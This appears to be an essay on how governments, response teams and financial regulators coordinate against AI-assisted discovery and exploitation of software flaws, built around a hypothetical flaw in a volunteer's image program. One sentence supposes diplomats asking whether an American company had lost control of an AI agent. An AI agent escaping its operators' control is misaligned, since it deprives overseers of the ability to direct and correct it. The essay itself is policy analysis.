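National cyber agencies can reach the people who run networks. In November 2023 the British and American agencies published voluntary guidelines for designing, developing, deploying and operating AI systems securely, and agencies from 16 other countries, including Chile, Nigeria and Singapore, endorsed them. The guidelines predate models that could do much hacking themselves. The Five Eyes warning of June 2026 dealt with that newer danger.

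A small group of states can publish joint advice within weeks because its members already share intelligence and don't have to ratify the text. But some of their cybersecurity agencies are close to organisations that attack foreign networks. Britain's NCSC, for instance, is part of GCHQ, the country's electronic intelligence agency. A Chinese researcher might hesitate to tell the NCSC about an unrepaired flaw, just as an American might hesitate to tell a Chinese ministry.

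Computer emergency response teams do more of the daily work. A national team takes reports of flaws and attacks, warns organisations in its country and asks foreign teams for help. FIRST, their worldwide association, brings together teams from governments, companies and universities. It also maintains a set of colour labels that show recipients in any country how widely they may share a message, from red for named people only to clear for everyone.

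Unlike the institute network, FIRST includes Chinese teams, but politics has still affected its membership. It suspended the Chinese company Huawei in 2019 because of American export controls, and suspended its Russian and Belarusian members after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. After the 2022 suspensions, software used in Russia still had flaws, and criminals there could still attack hospitals elsewhere.

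### One flaw in 100 countries

The example of the volunteer with the image program can show how the work of these groups connects. Suppose the volunteer lives in Germany, and products in 100 countries contain the program. A security firm in Seoul uses an AI system to scan the code and finds the missing check.

The Korean firm first has to reach the volunteer. An AI model can write the report in good German within seconds, so language causes little trouble. Finding the right address may take longer, since many small projects do not publish a contact for security reports. The volunteer may also have 200 other AI-written reports to read, many of them wrong. If the firm includes a working exploit, the volunteer can confirm the flaw in an hour, but anyone who intercepts the message will have the exploit too.

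The law would matter more if the finder were in Shanghai. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, the finder could tell the volunteer, who makes the software, but could not give unpublished details to any other foreign organisation, such as the German response team or an American phone company that uses the code. A Chinese manufacturer that learns of a flaw in its own product must report it to the industry ministry within two days. Western specialists fear that Chinese intelligence agencies can use these reports before anyone has repaired the flaws.

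From September 2026, European Union law also requires manufacturers to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in one of their products. The requirement covers far fewer flaws than the Chinese rule, but a company that sells in both markets may have to report the same flaw to governments that distrust each other.

The volunteer writes the one-line patch that evening. Phone and scanner manufacturers need time before publication to add it to their own products, but the volunteer does not know who they all are. A national response team can contact the manufacturers and set a common publication date.

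Each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. If each company independently has a 1% chance of leaking the secret, telling 20 companies gives an 18% chance of at least one leak, and telling 200 gives an 87% chance. The coordinator therefore has reason to keep the group small, and will probably choose large companies it already knows. Companies left out, such as a small manufacturer of hospital equipment in Peru, will learn about the flaw at the same time as attackers.

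Suppose a leak forces the volunteer to publish the patch at 6 pm on a Friday in December. In Fiji, it is already 5 am on Saturday, and nobody will have been at work by the time twenty hours have passed, at 1 am on Sunday. The national team's listed contact may also have changed jobs. In a country without a team, the German team might have to send the warning to a ministry whose staff do not know which hospitals use the program.

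Even after a prompt warning, local specialists have to identify the affected products, translate the instructions and tell each operator what to do. A hospital may then have to wait for the scanner's manufacturer, because installing the volunteer's patch directly could stop the machine from working. AI could shorten some of these steps by searching product lists and translating warnings, but the hospital would still need another scanner to use during the update.

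Regular tests of the contact directory would cut some of this delay at little cost. Manufacturers could also publish lists of the outside software in their products, so that a team in Fiji could search them for the image program as soon as the warning arrived.

### Has the time to respond really fallen to 20 hours?

Widely repeated figures suggest that attackers now leave almost no time for this work. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *AI Such as Mythos Preview Raises the Urgency of Cross-Border Flows* puts the average time between the discovery of a flaw and its confirmed use by an attacker at 2.3 years in 2018, 23.2 days in 2025 and 20 hours in 2026. It credits the figures to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association.

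The figures may not all measure the same thing. The article's 2018 figure refers to confirmed exploitation by a real attacker, but its 2026 figure refers to the time before "a working attack emerges". A researcher can build a working attack that no criminal ever uses. The figures also depend on whether the time is counted from when someone privately finds the flaw or from when the maker announces it, since those dates may be months apart.

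Recent averages can also look too short if they cover only flaws that attackers have already exploited. Suppose attackers exploit half of a year's flaws after one day and the other half after three years. An average calculated at the end of that year would include only the first half and come to one day. Four years later, the same calculation would give about 18 months, even though attackers' behavior hadn't changed. If the published average is calculated this way, some of the fall since 2018 may come from this effect.

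Tests of exploit-building show that AI has almost certainly shortened the time needed to turn a known flaw into an attack, though the thousandfold reduction is much less certain. Defenders should still plan for a possible attack within a day, because a fix would be unlikely to get from the volunteer to a hospital in Fiji within a month.

### Do data-localisation laws slow defence?

Data-localisation laws require organisations to keep some information inside a country. The Cross-Border Data Forum article argues that these laws help attackers, because criminals ignore them while defenders who follow them may be unable to compare usernames, network addresses and other traces that may count as personal data.

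The article draws on a 2024 study its author co-wrote with several colleagues, including a senior vice president of the security company CrowdStrike. In their model, halving the number of sensors that watch for attacks more than doubled the average detection time. They also described an attacker who tricks an employee in Europe and then moves into the same company's American network. If the American security team cannot see which European account the attacker used, it may lose track of the attacker. In a later study, the author found that limits on data transfers would affect 13 of 14 standard security controls.

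These findings come from a model and a review of security standards, and CrowdStrike has a commercial interest in moving data freely. The argument is still persuasive for detecting attacks, but it matters little in the first stages of the German example, because a report about a missing check in an image program need not contain personal data. The Chinese disclosure rules and an out-of-date contact list would cause more delay at those stages.

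The article recommends that governments avoid new limits on security data and create an explicit exception to existing ones. A narrow exception would be reasonable. It could let teams share the technical traces of an attack but limit how long they keep personal details and forbid other uses. Without such conditions, police or intelligence agencies could use the exception to collect information that privacy law would otherwise protect.

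Under the proposal, "aligned defenders" would share data with each other and presumably not with adversary countries. This limit is politically realistic, but the sensor model doesn't justify it, because a Chinese sensor might be the first to detect a criminal attack that later reaches Europe.

### What financial regulators can do

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) became involved soon after Mythos Preview appeared. In mid-May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief it, according to Chatham House. After a meeting in June, the FSB (2026) warned that frontier models might sharply increase cyber risk and that rushed or badly executed patching could add to the problems. For example, a bank that installs an untested patch may shut down its own payment system.

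At the end of August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors that cyber risk was the most immediate concern frontier AI raised for the financial system. *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* (Roland, 2026) quoted his warning that the risks "will not respect national borders". Bailey wanted firms to prepare for attacks that disrupted several institutions at once or a technology supplier they shared.

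The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has a wider reach than most of the smaller groups. Its members come from 24 countries and jurisdictions, including the United States, China and Russia, and it has contact with about 70 others through six regional groups. Officials from rival countries can therefore work on a shared problem there without starting a new dialogue. National supervisors can then inspect banks, require them to practise recovery and ask how they would manage if a cloud provider failed.

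In 2025 the Financial Stability Board (FSB) published a common format for reporting incidents to financial regulators. Other sectors could adapt it, since the lack of a shared format makes it hard to reconstruct AI-related attacks.

The FSB has less influence outside finance. In his letter, Bailey asked governments to support the safe release of AI models, but most finance ministries do not regulate AI developers. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* noted that many countries still lacked rules for deploying advanced models. Scott Bessent is unusual among the letter's recipients because he also leads the American side of the AI talks with China.

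The FSB has since issued 12 sound practices for adopting AI, listed in its *Reports to the G20*, but these concern banks' own use of AI more than attackers' use of it. Members met in Basel in November and made AI a priority for 2027, according to 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026). They also worried about the fast-growing debt behind AI investment, so regulators will have to divide their time between that and cyber risk.

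The G7's Cyber Expert Group advises finance ministries and central banks and has held exercises on cross-border attacks. Its statement on AI and cybersecurity, published in September 2025, seven months before Mythos Preview, described risks and questions for banks but did not set new rules. An exercise based on the volunteer's image program would be a useful next step, because banks in all seven countries might need the same repair on the same day.

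### The G7 coalition and the AI summits

The G7 governments discussed a US-led coalition on AI in 2026. Such a group would have an advantage over the institute network because the American government has influence over who can use American models. The coalition could agree on common checks for users, so that a bank approved in Japan would not have to repeat the process elsewhere. It could also promise members continued access to the models in a crisis.

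That promise would have to bind Washington as well as its partners. A coalition without protection against another export order like the one of June 2026 would ask its members to support American policy while leaving them dependent on American decisions. It would also confirm China's complaint about closed circles.

The AI summits have been more open. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where China joined the United States and others in a declaration that named cybersecurity as an area of particular concern. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and Switzerland is due to host the next in Geneva in 2027.

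The 2024 Seoul summit produced the outcomes most relevant to cyber-capable AI. Leaders of ten countries and the EU backed the plan that became the institute network, and 16 companies, including China's Zhipu, promised to set limits beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. The companies chose these limits themselves, and no government could enforce them.

Summits can start such projects because leaders want something to announce, but they are poor at following up because the host and its priorities change each time. In Geneva, governments could ask each company that made a promise in Seoul what it did when its models became able to find zero-days, which would be more useful than issuing another general declaration.

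### Should middle powers align or coordinate?

Chatham House describes two strategies for middle powers, which have diplomatic and technical weight but do not host the leading AI developers. The first is alignment, in which a country offers an American or Chinese company public data, energy or preferential treatment in return for advanced models or help with AI infrastructure. The United Arab Emirates, for example, gets nationwide chatbot access through an OpenAI programme. The second is coordination, in which middle powers share information, negotiate as a group and prepare together for a crisis.

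Alignment can bring benefits sooner than a joint institution, and a country that urgently needs to check its power grid cannot wait for one. But Chatham House warns that alignment does not guarantee access in a crisis and that data centres are only weakly connected to cyber defence. Nine days after it published this analysis, the American export order showed how quickly a partner could lose access.

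Coordination would build on the institute network and the joint advice of cyber agencies. Chatham House wants the network to share information about threats and support response teams that could help across borders. It also suggests that middle powers use their leverage as customers, since AI companies want their clients' trust and would not benefit from a disruption that affects everyone. This might win better terms from Anthropic or OpenAI, but it would have been of little use in June, when the decision was the Commerce Department's to make.

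Most countries will probably do some of both. Britain, for example, has close ties with American developers and also coordinates the network. An arrangement is better judged by whether the country could still defend its hospitals if the foreign supplier suddenly withdrew its model. An aligned country can prepare for a withdrawal by training its own specialists and keeping a backup model.

Chatham House also proposes that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain host backchannels (unofficial or discreet routes for messages) for an AI-related cyber crisis, particularly if the talks between the United States and China stall. Switzerland has the clearest experience, because it has represented American interests in Iran since 1980 and carried messages between the two governments.

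Chinese officials who got no reply on the incident channel could ask a Swiss diplomat to find out whether an American company had lost control of an AI agent. The diplomat would need a technical adviser and the phone numbers of people who could answer the question. Passing messages through a third country takes time, so this would work better for a dispute over who was responsible than for an attack that had to be stopped within minutes.

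Britain has more technical knowledge through AISI, but China may doubt the neutrality of a Five Eyes member. Singapore also belongs to the institute network and might be easier for both sides to accept. The three countries could share the work, with Britain preparing technical explanations and one of the others relaying messages.

### Trust and exclusion

Small groups can discuss unpatched flaws because each member knows who else will see the details. The risk of a leak grows with the number of recipients, so it would be unreasonable to expect the institute network to send details of a zero-day to almost 200 governments before a patch exists.

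The disadvantages fall largely on countries outside these groups. The institute network covers 35 countries even if every EU member is counted, so at least 65 of the 100 countries that use the image program are outside it. Kenya is the only African member, and its contribution to the joint test shows what others might add. Kenyan testers wrote fraud tasks for AI agents that referred to M-Pesa, the mobile payment service used across Kenya, which testers in London might not have thought to include.

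The Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (2025) reports that participants at a 2025 Oxford conference similarly warned that unilateral efforts could produce rules that overlook developing countries, and that AI and cybersecurity experts still worked largely apart. The centre has developed a way for governments to measure how ready they are for AI-related cyber threats, and Mongolia and Cyprus ran the first trials. Such an assessment could help a country decide whether it most needs trained staff, a response team or access to an AI model.

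Groups that exclude China can still test Chinese open-weight models, but they will find it harder to persuade Chinese developers to give warning before a release, or to learn about flaws that Chinese researchers have found. China is also promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Xi Jinping said in July 2026 would be a milestone in the history of AI, according to China's state broadcaster. Two separate sets of testing standards would make it harder for the American and Chinese governments to compare results.

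Governments could temporarily limit some information to a small group. The group would keep a flaw confidential until the patch was ready, then send the same warning to every national response team, including China's and Fiji's, at a fixed hour, in several languages and with a list of affected products. Once the patch is public, attackers can study it too, so holding back the warning would no longer protect anyone.
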